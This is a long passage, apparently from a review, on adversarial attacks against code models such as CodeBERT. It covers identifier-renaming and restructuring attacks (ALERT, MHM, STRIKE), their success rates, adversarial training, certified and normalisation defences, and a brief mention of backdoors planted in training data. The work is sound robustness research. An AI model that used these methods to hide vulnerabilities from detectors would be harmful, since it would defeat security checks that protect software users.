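These results weaken the case for a general trade-off between attack success and naturalness, but only for small victim models. Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 and two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. They attacked the newer two only on vulnerability detection, and neither has more than about 1.5 billion parameters. STRIKE succeeded against the Qwen model 99.96% of the time, but that model's accuracy on unedited code was only 61.86%. When a model is this easy to mislead, an attack can succeed using only edits that look natural. Such edits might fail more often against a stronger model, and the trade-off could return.

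## What does a success rate say about a model's robustness?

An attack's success rate can be misleading about a model's robustness. If an attack misleads the model on half of its inputs, concluding that the model isn't robust assumes that it had good grounds for its original answers and that the benchmark's labels are correct. If the attack works on only 1% of inputs, concluding that the model is robust assumes that the attack found most of the edits that would have worked. The edits may also be unlike any in the code the model will be used on.

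### One attack, two datasets

ALERT misled a CodeBERT vulnerability detector on 53.62% of functions in the 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, but on 4.23% in the 2023 comparison by Du and colleagues. The two groups used the same attack and pre-trained model but fine-tuned the model on different data. Yang and colleagues used Devign, which contains real C functions, and their detector was right 63.76% of the time. Du and colleagues used the artificial Java programs of the OWASP Benchmark, and their detector was right 98.70% of the time. On the Java part of Juliet, ALERT's success rate was 0.14%.

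Part of the gap may come from confidence, because a detector that is right only 64% of the time probably gives many answers with confidence close to the 0.5 threshold. If renaming can lower the confidence by at most 0.10 on any function, it can flip an answer that starts at 0.58 but not one that starts at 0.95. Two detectors could therefore be equally sensitive to names and still have very different success rates.

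Some of its right answers are also likely to be lucky. As a rough illustration, suppose a detector has real grounds for its answer on a share k of the functions and tosses a coin on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 63.76% gives k = 27.52%. Coin tosses would account for the other 36.24 percentage points, or 57% of the correct answers. ALERT could then reach a success rate of 53.62% by changing only answers that were guesses. At an accuracy of 98.70%, lucky guesses would make up only 1.3% of the correct answers. Real detectors don't divide their answers this neatly, but the calculation shows why a success rate means little unless the accuracy is also given.

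The two figures can also be combined into accuracy under attack, the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right:

accuracy under attack = accuracy × (1 − success rate)

This gives about 30% for Devign and 94.5% for OWASP. The true values are slightly higher if some functions have no variable to rename. Accuracy under attack also exposes a useless detector whose attack success rate looks good. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), 45.61% of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable". A program that always answered "not vulnerable" would detect nothing, yet its attack success rate would be 0% because no edit could change its answer. Its accuracy under attack would be about 54%.

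The choice of data can even reverse the order of the victim models. Du and colleagues also ran ALERT against clone detectors trained on two different datasets:

| Victim | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 14.48% | 6.85% |
| CodeGPT | 6.59% | 20.42% |
| PLBART | 9.10% | 36.67% |

CodeBERT was the easiest of the three models to mislead on BigCloneBench and the hardest on Google Code Jam, so anyone who claims that one model is more robust than another should name the dataset.

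### Wrong labels in Devign

Devign collected code changes that appeared to fix security flaws, had people check them, and labelled as vulnerable every function that such a change modified. But a fix often modifies harmless functions too. If a programmer adds a size parameter to one unsafe function, every function that calls it has to change as well, and all of them get the label.

Three groups have since reread samples of the functions labelled vulnerable, and their results differ widely. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, two researchers judged the label correct for 80% of 70 functions. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, confirmed 47% of 100. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, confirmed 24% of 50.

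These gaps are too wide to be sampling error alone, and the groups applied different standards. The 2023 researchers accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, and counted unclear cases as correct. Risse and colleagues required the function itself to be the source of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected a function if the flaw was spread across several functions. Even by the most generous standard, one "vulnerable" label in five is wrong.

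If a test example is mislabeled, an attack can count as successful when it actually corrects the model's prediction. Suppose a harmless function is labeled "vulnerable" and the detector also classifies it as vulnerable. If ALERT renames a variable and the prediction changes to "not vulnerable", the attack counts as a success even though the new prediction is correct.

This may happen often. The 2023 researchers tested LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, on the Devign functions they had reread. The original labels marked every function in the sample as vulnerable, so every "vulnerable" answer LineVul gave counted as right. Under the corrected labels, its precision (the share of its "vulnerable" answers that are right) was 29% lower. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a sizable share of the "correct" answers an attack starts from are false alarms.

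A changed answer is evidence of a problem even if the label is wrong, because the two versions of the function behave identically and one of the detector's two answers must therefore be wrong. However, wrong labels undermine the claim that the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Risse and colleagues also found that all 47 of the Devign functions they confirmed as vulnerable were vulnerable only because of something outside the function. In an example from another dataset, a function divides by the parameter `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero. Whether that can happen depends on the code that calls the function, which the detector isn't given. Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled safe from three datasets and could describe contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

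If the function alone doesn't determine the answer, a detector can beat chance only by using clues that happen to correlate with the label. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts, without information about word order or code structure. It reached 63.2% accuracy on Devign, almost matching the CodeBERT detector that ALERT attacked. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that CodeBERT relies on the same clues, but if it does, and names are among them, ALERT's 53.62% success rate reflects the benchmark as much as the model.

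Artificial benchmarks have better labels because their creators insert the flaws on purpose. The 2023 researchers found no wrong labels in their sample from the C and C++ part of Juliet, but only 16.3% of its functions had no near-duplicate with the same label. A detector could do well on such data by recognising a template, which renaming variables might not hide. Du and colleagues removed exact copies from their Java version, but near-copies may remain. ALERT's low success rates in their tests could therefore mean that the detectors had learned the templates well.

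ALERT's 4.23% on OWASP isn't a sign of general robustness in any case, since MHM misled the same detector on 57.12% of the programs.

### Why a failed search proves little

An attack's success rate, counting only valid edits, is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which some valid edit could mislead the model. The true share may be higher because a failed attack rules out only the versions of the program it tried.

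The clone detector that Du and colleagues built on CodeBERT shows how loose this bound can be. StyleTransfer succeeded on 0.42% of the pairs, or at most 17 of the 4,000 in the test set, while MHM succeeded on 47.13%. Anyone who had run only StyleTransfer might have called the detector robust.

The detector may still be vulnerable to restructured statements, since StyleTransfer tried at most 500 undirected variants per input. Later evidence suggests that more thorough rewriting can fool clone detectors. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors with 51 rewriting rules. Nine rules change names or constants, and the other 42 change expressions, statements, conditions or loops.

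F1 combines missed clones and false alarms in one score. It started above 90% in 25 combinations of a detector and a dataset, and applying all the rules together lowered it by at least 10 points in 21 of these. The rules include renaming, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of restructuring, but it does weaken the idea that training on varied clone pairs protects detectors in general.

Xu and colleagues also compared different ways of making the same kind of change. For example, an if statement can become a switch statement in which several cases share one block of code or each have their own copy. With the same number of edits in the same places, different versions of a change led to a similar total loss but could cause errors on different pairs. A test that includes only one version of each edit will miss some of these errors.

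An edit can change a detector's answer even when its scores still separate clones from other pairs. Suppose an edit lowers the score for a true clone from 0.90 to 0.45 and the score for an unrelated pair from 0.30 to 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now misses the clone, but a threshold of 0.4 would still separate the two pairs. Xu and colleagues found losses of this kind, as well as cases where the scores no longer separated clones from other pairs. A success rate counts both in the same way, although only the first can be fixed easily, by adjusting the threshold.

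The success rate also depends on the attack's limits. In one experiment, Du and colleagues let WIR-Random rename only identifiers in `for` statements. It misled the CodeBERT clone detector in 3.08% of cases when it could rename one identifier and in 14.29% when it could rename three. MHM misled the same detector in 16.11% of cases with just one, probably in large part because it makes many more attempts.

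The success rate also depends on the search method. When Yang and colleagues gave ALERT and MHM the same lists of candidate names, ALERT's search beat MHM's. A longer search doesn't make up for a narrow choice of edits, though. Hooda and colleagues got a much stronger test from new kinds of edit than from more versions of old ones. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of research that tests models with such edits, also warns that a narrow range of edits can miss deeper weaknesses.

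Researchers can guarantee a model's robustness only for a small, fixed set of edits. If a function has two variables and each can keep its name or take one of 30 others, there are 961 versions, few enough to test them all. If the model gives the same answer for every version, it is robust to those name changes on that function. The result doesn't cover other names or other functions.

### The worst case and the average case

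"Robustness" can refer to two quantities. Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs that a model gets right under every allowed edit. Average-case robustness is the share of edited inputs it gets right when the edits are typical and not chosen to mislead it.

A model's average robustness can be much higher than its worst-case robustness. Suppose there are 1,000 functions, each with 100 plausible renamings, and exactly one renaming of each function misleads the model. A programmer who picks a renaming at random will cause an error 1% of the time, so the model is 99% robust on average. An attacker who can try all 100 will succeed on every function, so the model's worst-case robustness is 0%.

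ALERT and MHM both give evidence about the worst case, because they search for an edit that works. ALERT uses more natural names, but it still picks the most harmful ones. Even StyleTransfer's undirected variants count against the model if any one of them succeeds. To measure the average case, a researcher has to choose the edits without looking at the model's answers and count every result, including the ones where nothing changed.

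The worst case matters for a malware scanner, since an attacker can keep trying. If the goal is a tool that works equally well on code by different programmers, the average matters more, and it matters whether the edits look like real code.

### Seven program-repair tools under ordinary edits

Le-Cong and colleagues measured something close to the average case for automatic program repair. They took the 1,098 edits that developers had rated for naturalness, applied them to faulty Java methods, and ran seven repair tools on the edited code. They compiled their list of candidate tools in February 2023, so these results are historical.

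Each tool received the exact location of the bug and proposed a set of patches. The researchers ran the project's tests on the patches until one passed, and then two researchers independently judged whether that patch was correct. They gave each bug one of three grades: no patch passed the tests, a patch passed but was wrong, or the patch was correct. They recorded a change whenever the edited version of a bug got a different grade from the original.

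Edits that developers rated natural made up 58.4% of all edits and caused 52.4% of the changed outcomes. Unnatural edits made up 19.5% of the edits and caused 24.6% of the changes, which Le-Cong and colleagues call false alarms. The remaining changes came from edits on which the raters disagreed. An unnatural edit was therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change the outcome, a modest difference.

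The next table covers only the natural edits, which applied to 204 bugs. A bug can appear under both "better" and "worse" because most bugs had several edited versions.

| Tool | Outcome changed | Better | Worse | Correct fixes, original | Correct fixes, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SequenceR | 8.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Recoder | 13.7% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| AlphaRepair | 16.2% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
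| InCoder | 21.1% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| SelfAPR | 21.6% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| RewardRepair | 23.0% | 7.8% | 15.7% | 19.6% | 15.2% |
| RepairLLaMA | 29.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% |

Many of the changes in results were improvements. For AlphaRepair, the edits helped on almost as many bugs as they hurt. An attack success rate would omit these improvements because it is measured only on inputs the model got right before the edits.

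The last column is more useful than the first for choosing a tool. SequenceR is the most robust tool by the first column and RepairLLaMA the least, but SequenceR fixed few of the original bugs, so it had few correct fixes to lose, and it lost more than a fifth of them. RepairLLaMA fixed more of the edited bugs than any other tool fixed of the originals. The first column also counts a bug if any of its natural edits changed the outcome, while the last column averages over the edits.

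The edits also affected how the tools compared. RewardRepair led InCoder by 3.4 percentage points on the original bugs and trailed it by 0.7 on the edited ones. (The paper's text names SelfAPR as the tool that fell behind, but the figures in its table match RewardRepair.) The 0.7-point gap is only one or two bugs, so the two tools are best described as about equal after the edits.

Including the unnatural edits made some tools look much worse. With all the edits, the share of bugs for which SelfAPR found a patch that passed the tests fell by 24.3% in relative terms, compared with 15.8% for RewardRepair. With only natural edits, the drops were 14.6% and 12.4%, so most of the gap between the two tools disappeared. But RepairLLaMA's share of correct fixes fell by about 23% with or without the unnatural edits.

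These differences don't come from naturalness alone, because the natural test also contained a different mix of edits. Developers rejected most of the restructured statements, so leaving out unnatural and disputed edits reduced the number of bugs with a structural edit from 71 to 18. The number with a renaming fell only from 209 to 192.

Natural edits can also disrupt a model more than synthetic ones. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected common patterns of change from real projects, such as moving repeated statements into a new function. They had a language model apply these patterns to other software without aiming to hide its security flaws. An AI agent searching for the flaws succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code, 49.7% after synthetic edits and 36.8% after the natural ones. These edits are natural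 in the sense that programmers make them in practice, but they can change the code much more than renaming a variable does.

### What unnatural edits can still show

Failures that occur only on strange code matter little if the goal is better performance on ordinary code, but unnatural edits can still show what a model relies on. If a vulnerability detector changes its answer when "buffer" is renamed "zzq9", the name must have influenced the answer, even though no programmer would choose "zzq9". A natural replacement such as "queue" might not reveal this, because it gives the model much the same hint as "buffer".

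The test shows that names affect the model's output, but it doesn't show why. The model may have relied on the old name, or the new one may have disrupted it just by being unfamiliar. A researcher could try to separate these explanations by also replacing the old name with a plain placeholder such as "var0", which removes the hint the old name gave but is much less unfamiliar.

It isn't always a fault for a model to use names. A parameter called `user_input` suggests that its value comes from outside the program, which is relevant to security and may not be visible anywhere else in the function. Relying on names becomes a weakness when the rest of the code determines the answer and the model still follows the name, or when an attacker controls the names.

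### What a test report should state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report also gives:

- the dataset, how its creators assigned the labels, and any known error rate
- the model's accuracy before the attack and under it, and the number of inputs attacked
- the permitted edits, including the source of any new names and the number of candidates
- the search method and its limits on queries, rounds and changes per program
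- how the researchers checked that the edits preserved the program's behaviour and the right answer
- who or what judged the edits natural, and results for natural and unnatural edits separately
- whether the figure describes the worst edit found or the average over all edits
- how many answers improved
- for models with random outputs, how often the answer changes when the same unedited code is run again

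In ALERT's best-known result, from 2022, the attack changed a CodeBERT vulnerability detector's prediction on 53.62% of the Devign functions the detector had classified correctly, using up to 30 candidate names for each occurrence of a variable. This lowered the detector's accuracy from 63.76% to about 30%. Later audits judged between 24% and 80% of the dataset's "vulnerable" labels to be correct. The success rate is a lower bound on how often some renaming could change the detector's prediction, and it doesn't measure errors under ordinary edits.

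## Does training on edited code make models more robust?

Training on edited code usually makes a model better at handling the same kinds of edit, but the gain may not carry over to others. Researchers often measure the gain on examples they prepared before the training, which overstates it. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes this training as the main defence emerging for large code models and warns that it can worsen results on ordinary code.

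### Retraining on ALERT's examples

Yang and colleagues used ALERT to strengthen the models it had attacked. They ran it on each model's training set, skipping inputs that the model misclassified or that had no variable to rename. For every other input, they added the first edited version that misled the model or, if the attack failed, the version that lowered the model's confidence most. They then fine-tuned the model on the original and edited code together, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

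They tested the retrained models on the successful examples from their earlier attacks. The original models had got all of these wrong, so their score was 0%. After retraining, CodeBERT answered 87.59% of ALERT's examples correctly on average, and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. (One line of the paper gives 93.31%, but the table and abstract agree on 92.32%.)

The scores were lower on examples from MHM-NS, at 67.89% for CodeBERT and 75.93% for GraphCodeBERT. MHM-NS takes its names from ALERT's lists and differs only in how it searches, but the protection still weakened. GraphCodeBERT did worst in clone detection, with 48.28%.

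### Why old examples overstate the gain

ALERT stops as soon as the victim's answer changes, so many of its examples only just mislead the model. In the attack that renamed "extradata" to "extadata", the victim's confidence in the right answer ended at 0.479. A retrained model would need to raise it by little more than 0.02 to get that example right. Extra training on unedited code might also do this, but the experiment has no control model trained that way.

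A new attack could also find new examples. Suppose ALERT can try 30 names for a variable and only "queue" misleads the original model. If the retrained model handles "queue" but fails on "list", it gets the old example right, but a new attack would still succeed. Yang and colleagues didn't run ALERT against the retrained models, so their result doesn't mean that ALERT's success rate fell to 12.41%.

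The score also isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because the examples came only from functions that the original model had classified correctly. In vulnerability detection, the retrained CodeBERT got 88.11% of ALERT's examples right, while the original model's accuracy on unedited code was 63.76%.

The 2026 experiments with STRIKE have the same limitation, because Duan and colleagues didn't attack any of the retrained models again. They split each test set in two, then attacked the first part to make extra training examples and the second to make test examples, keeping only the successful attacks for the test. They did this with several attacks, so they could train a model on one attack's examples and test it on another's.

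In vulnerability detection, models retrained on STRIKE's examples classified 68.62% of STRIKE's test examples correctly, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Models retrained on CODA's examples got 55.36% right, and those retrained on ALERT's got 50.84%. Random guessing would get about 50% on this yes-or-no task, so training on ALERT's renamings gave almost no visible protection against STRIKE, which also restructures code.

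Training on other attacks' examples helped more in clone detection. Models retrained on examples from ITGen and BeamAttack, which only rename identifiers, got 77.69% and 75.06% of STRIKE's examples right. In summarisation, all the retrained models scored well below the BLEU of around 20 that they reached on unedited code. On ALERT's examples, which had lowered the original models' BLEU scores to 0, the average was 13.64 after training on STRIKE's examples and 12.93 after training on ALERT's own.

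*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), a study of attacks on code-search models, also tests adversarial fine-tuning against attacks prepared in advance.

### Training against the worst edit

A stricter approach looks for harmful edits throughout the training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expressed this in 2020 as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

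Here, w stands for the model's weights, x for a program and y for the right answer. Qᵏ is the set of all sequences of k permitted edits, and q(x) is the program after applying one such sequence, q. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the sequence that gives the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Suppose the loss for a program is 0.2 without edits, 0.5 after renaming a parameter, 0.9 after adding a print statement and 1.3 after both. With k = 1, which allows only one edit, the model trains on the version with the print statement. Once training has lowered that loss to 0.4, renaming is the single edit with the highest loss, so the model trains on the renamed version next. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, chose their examples once, before retraining began.

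Finding the true maximum is too slow for practical training. With eight kinds of edit and k = 5, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences for each program, before choosing the words to insert. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained with k = 1. They also made the edits in advance, leaving blanks for new names and text, and used the gradient during training only to fill those blanks.

They then attacked each trained model directly. The next table shows F1 scores for predicting Java method names, with and without an attack that used the most damaging single edit it could find. Seq2seq is the model that reads tokens.

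| Training | Seq2seq, unedited | Seq2seq, attacked | Code2seq, unedited | Code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| Randomly edited programs added | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Worst edit, random words | 40.0 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Worst edit, worst words | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

Adding randomly edited programs to the training data didn't help code2seq under attack, but training against the worst edits helped both models. It also raised their scores on unedited code, so the drop in those scores that the 2025 survey warns about isn't inevitable.

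Training with single edits even helped against sequences of five edits. On another Java dataset, a five-edit attack lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the specially trained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7. The attack tried a random sample of the possible sequences, so a full search might lower the scores further. These are historical results for small models, but they are better evidence of robustness than a score on old examples.

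### Edits that the training left out

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same eight kinds of edit for training and for the attacks. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested what happens when the edits differ. They applied one kind of edit to the training data, then tested the detector on code with the same edit and on code with each of the others. They did this for each of 11 kinds of edit, with six detectors and two datasets.

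When detectors were trained and tested on the same edits, training recovered an average of 69.0% of the lost score on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. When the test edits were different, training increased the drop in score by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. The detectors had apparently learned to handle particular edits rather than to ignore any change that doesn't affect what the code does.

Risse and Böhme point out that Yang and colleagues' test with MHM-NS didn't address this problem, because ALERT and MHM both rename variables.

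They also tested whether detectors change their answer when a vulnerability is repaired. They collected 26,200 C functions, half vulnerable and half the repaired versions of those functions. Detectors trained on ordinary data did worse than random guessing on average. Training a model to give the same answer for equivalent programs doesn't solve this, because the model must also detect a small edit that removes a flaw.

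### Teaching a model that two programs match

The methods described so far train a model on one task. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InvPT, which instead continues the general training that comes before fine-tuning. InvPT trains the model to represent equivalent programs by similar vectors. It uses six kinds of edit, including random variable names, loop conversions and reversed if statements.

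InvPT combines masked language modelling with a contrastive loss, which falls as equivalent programs move closer together and unrelated ones move apart. For a program i and an equivalent version p, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(i, p)/0.1) / the sum of exp(cos(i, j)/0.1) over all other programs j in the batch ]

cos is the cosine similarity of two programs' vectors. Suppose the batch contains i, p and one unrelated program. If i's similarity is 0.9 to p and 0.7 to the unrelated program, the loss is about 0.13. If the similarities are instead 0.7 and 0.9, the loss is about 2.13. When a batch contains several versions of a function, InvPT treats all of them as matches. It also pairs programs with themselves, hiding different tokens in each copy.

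He and colleagues applied InvPT to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two versions of ContraBERT, a similar model. They trained only on Java and Python code, using about 80 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips per model. They then fine-tuned the models for clone detection and code classification, and applied all six edits together to the test programs. The table shows CodeBERT's clone-detection results, scored from 0 to 100 by how well the model ranks solutions to the same problem above others.

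| Test set | CodeBERT, unedited | CodeBERT, edited | InvPT, unedited | InvPT, edited | InvPT without contrastive loss, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 77.28 | 51.16 | 82.44 | 59.27 | 56.12 |
| Python800 | 83.71 | 62.17 | 85.63 | 70.55 | 68.27 |
| C++1400 | 56.21 | 25.59 | 57.80 | 31.43 | 28.47 |
| POJ104 (C and C++) | 85.47 | 55.96 | 88.81 | 62.03 | 57.51 |

InvPT also helped with C and C++, although its extra training included neither language. Across all four models, it raised scores on edited code by a median of 8.07 points in clone detection and 3.56 in classification. But these gains reversed a median of only 29.6% of the drop the edits had caused in clone detection, and 8.7% in classification.

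Without the contrastive loss, CodeBERT kept slightly more than half of its average gain on edited code, so much of the benefit came from further training on a mixture of original and edited code. He and colleagues nevertheless call the contrastive loss the main source of the improvement. They didn't test the simpler option of adding the same edits during fine-tuning.

The test programs combined edits that appeared only one at a time in InvPT's training, but that training included all six kinds. He et al. therefore claim robustness only to this family of edits. No attack searched for the most harmful version of each program, so the scores don't measure worst-case robustness.

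### Voting over renamed copies

A defence can also leave the model unchanged. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, which makes 100 copies of each input and randomly alters about 90% of the names in each copy by inserting, replacing or deleting characters, so "env" might become "enQv". The model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer. An adversarial example often depends on one carefully chosen name, so altering that name may undo the attack.

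The table shows attack success rates against CodeBERT.

| Attack | Vulnerabilities, undefended | Vulnerabilities, ENBECOME | Clones, undefended | Clones, ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12% | 8.80% | 8.71% | 0.95% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 8.74% | 17.73% | 1.36% |
| CODA | 44.39% | 11.70% | 38.10% | 1.68% |
| Average | 42.43% | 9.74% | 21.51% | 1.33% |

Retraining with *RoPGen*'s method lowered the average for vulnerability detection only to 21.77%. ENBECOME also barely changed accuracy on unedited code, which went from 61.86% to 62.15%. (The abstract reports a drop of 0.29%, but the table shows a rise.) ENBECOME is slower, however, taking 0.724 seconds per vulnerability prediction, compared with about 0.01 for a retrained model.

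Han and colleagues don't say whether the attacks searched against the vote itself or only against the undefended model. In the second case, these figures have the same weakness as the tests of adversarial fine-tuning. An attacker who could query the defended system might find names that still mislead most of the copies.

### What the certificate covers

ENBECOME also calculates a certified radius r for each input. This is meant to guarantee that renaming up to r identifiers can't change the vote. The proof assumes that each copy shows k of the program's h names, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If an attacker changes r names, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

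β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a copy shows none of the changed names, it looks the same as a copy of the original program, so the model must give the same answer. Let a and b be the lower and upper estimates of the share of copies that get the right answer. ENBECOME certifies r if

a − β × b > 0.5

An invented case has ten names, one of them visible in each copy, and estimates of 0.90 and 0.98. Changing four names gives β = 0.4 and a result of 0.508, which passes, but changing five gives a result of 0.41, which fails. The certified radius is therefore 4.

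The proof has two problems. First, ENBECOME as tested alters names without hiding them. A copy of "buffer" might contain "bufxer" and a copy of "queue" might contain "quzue", so the model's input still differs between the two names, which the proof assumes cannot happen. Second, multiplying β by b assumes that a copy's chance of getting the right answer doesn't depend on whether it shows a changed name, but it may. A safe version would subtract β alone. In the invented case, that gives exactly 0.5 for four names, so the radius falls to 3.

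Even without these problems, the certificate would cover only consistent renaming of up to r identifiers in that particular input, whatever the new names are. It applies to the vote, not the underlying model, and because it relies on a random sample of copies, it holds with a probability of at least 99.9% rather than with certainty. It doesn't cover structural edits such as loop changes, reordered statements or dead code. CODA also makes structural edits, so ENBECOME's success against CODA is only experimental evidence.

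The average radius was 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers in vulnerability detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 in clone detection. Many attacks rename more identifiers than that. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' tests, ALERT replaced about six variables per successful attack on GraphCodeBERT models.

### Rewriting code to a standard form

A simpler defence is to cancel out the edits before the code reaches the model. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, rewrite every program to a standard form, both in training and in use. For example, they turn every for loop into a while loop and split conditions that contain several tests. If all the versions an attacker can make have the same standard form, the model receives the same input each time and gives the same answer.

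That guarantee requires a perfect rewriting tool. FastNorm, the practical tool, applies its rules until none fits, but it may still leave two equivalent programs looking different. Against the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues, it improved accuracy on edited programs by up to 70% over undefended models and 45% over adversarial training. Preparing the defence took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training.

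A standard form can also erase evidence that the model needs. Suppose Alice wrote 60% of a set of programs, Bob wrote the rest, and their programs differ only in how the loops are written. Once every loop looks the same, a model trained to identify the author can do no better than always answer "Alice", which is right 60% of the time. Vulnerability detection avoids this problem in principle, because equivalent programs have the same flaws.

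FastNorm covers 35 of the attack's 42 edits. Wang and colleagues left out edits that rename variables and functions, because undoing them could hide who really wrote the program. They also left out edits that move a function's code into the places that call it, because other files may still need the function.

For vulnerability detection, a tool could rename the variables "var0", "var1" and so on, in order of appearance. This would cancel ALERT's renaming, but it would also remove useful hints such as `user_input`. An attacker could still change which number each variable gets by swapping two declarations, unless the tool also put the declarations in a standard order.

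Converting code to a standard form may work less well against attacks on the training data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies attackers who plant code patterns in the training data so that the trained model gives a wrong answer whenever its input contains them. Forcing all the training code into a fixed style had "very limited success". A trigger can combine several patterns, so removing one may weaken the attack without stopping it.

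No tool can give two programs the same standard form exactly when they are equivalent, because comparing the forms would then decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is an undecidable problem. Any practical tool therefore uses a limited list of rules, and an attacker can look for edits that those rules don't cover.

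## Do large language models and coding agents have the same weakness?

Large language models and coding agents also do worse on edited code, but the drop varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting what short Python functions return fell by less than one percentage point when researchers renamed the variables. AI agents searching real C and C++ projects for security flaws lost more than a third of their successes after other researchers refactored the code.

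Results for CodeBERT don't show whether current models have the same weakness. Researchers fine-tune CodeBERT to choose a label in a single step. Current large language models are far bigger, follow written instructions and often reason at length before answering. As agents, they can also open other files and run the program and its tests, so they can check a wrong guess about what a renamed variable holds. These abilities could make names matter less. But larger models were also trained on more public code, including the code in many benchmarks, and an edit could make memorized code harder to recall. Even STRIKE, an attack from September 2026, targeted only models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so evidence about larger models has to come from other experiments.

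*ReCode* (2022) was an early test of models that write code. It makes more than 30 kinds of natural edit to the start of a function, including changes to its English description, name, syntax and layout. The model must then complete the function. Scores measure worst-case performance, so a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every edited version it is given. The models tested were CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, which are now outdated. In an example reprinted in Yang's *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen completes a function correctly but fails after the function is renamed.

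### Models that answer once

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, April 2026) tested renaming and structural edits separately on 14 models. Each model read a short Python function and an input, and had to predict the output without running the code. The renaming replaced every identifier with a common name from other Python projects, so the new names were ordinary but didn't fit the function. The structural edits swapped operands, exchanged the branches of if statements, converted loops and added dead code. The table shows five of the models.

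| Model | Original code | Renaming | Structural edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B distilled version | 66.13% | 61.25% | 61.66% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Nemotron, structural edits did more harm than renaming, the reverse of the usual result for CodeBERT. The task may explain this, because names have no effect on a function's output, while a restructured function can take more steps to trace. GPT-5.2's drop of 23 points needs a separate explanation, because its accuracy also fell to 76.17% on the original functions and inputs when Spiess and colleagues only added advice about types and exceptions to the prompt.

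Reasoning before answering seems to help. *TREAT* (October 2025) reported that performance fell much less for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason first, than for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly and lost more than 20% on average. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 6.7% when answering directly, about the same as the 6.5% lost by the newer Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. Some of the edits also added misleading English text to the code, and these tended to lower performance more, so the averages don't measure the effect of renaming or restructuring alone.

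Two tests from early 2026 found little weakness. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) used vulnerable code that an earlier attack had rewritten to get past GPT-4. Without a hint about the flaw, GPT-4 recognised 12% of it, GPT-5 mini 94.67% and GPT-5.4 88.67%. However, nobody had searched for edits that mislead the two newer models, and a score on vulnerable code doesn't measure false alarms on safe code. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that language models still recognised most implementations of known algorithms after the researchers replaced the names with random ones.

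AdvCodeGen, the attack by Jung and colleagues, fooled vulnerability detectors far more often than ALERT did. Across six detectors and two datasets, its average success rate was 51.18%, compared with 16.09% for ALERT. On the BigVul dataset, AdvCodeGen succeeded 81.5% of the time against StarCoder2, while ALERT succeeded 0.66% of the time. GraphCodeBERT was the exception, since ALERT fooled it on 52.07% of the BigVul functions and AdvCodeGen on only 14.37%. But the detectors had between 60 million and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had fine-tuned all of them on the task. The results therefore add to the evidence on small classifiers but don't show how well the attack would work on GPT-5 or Claude.

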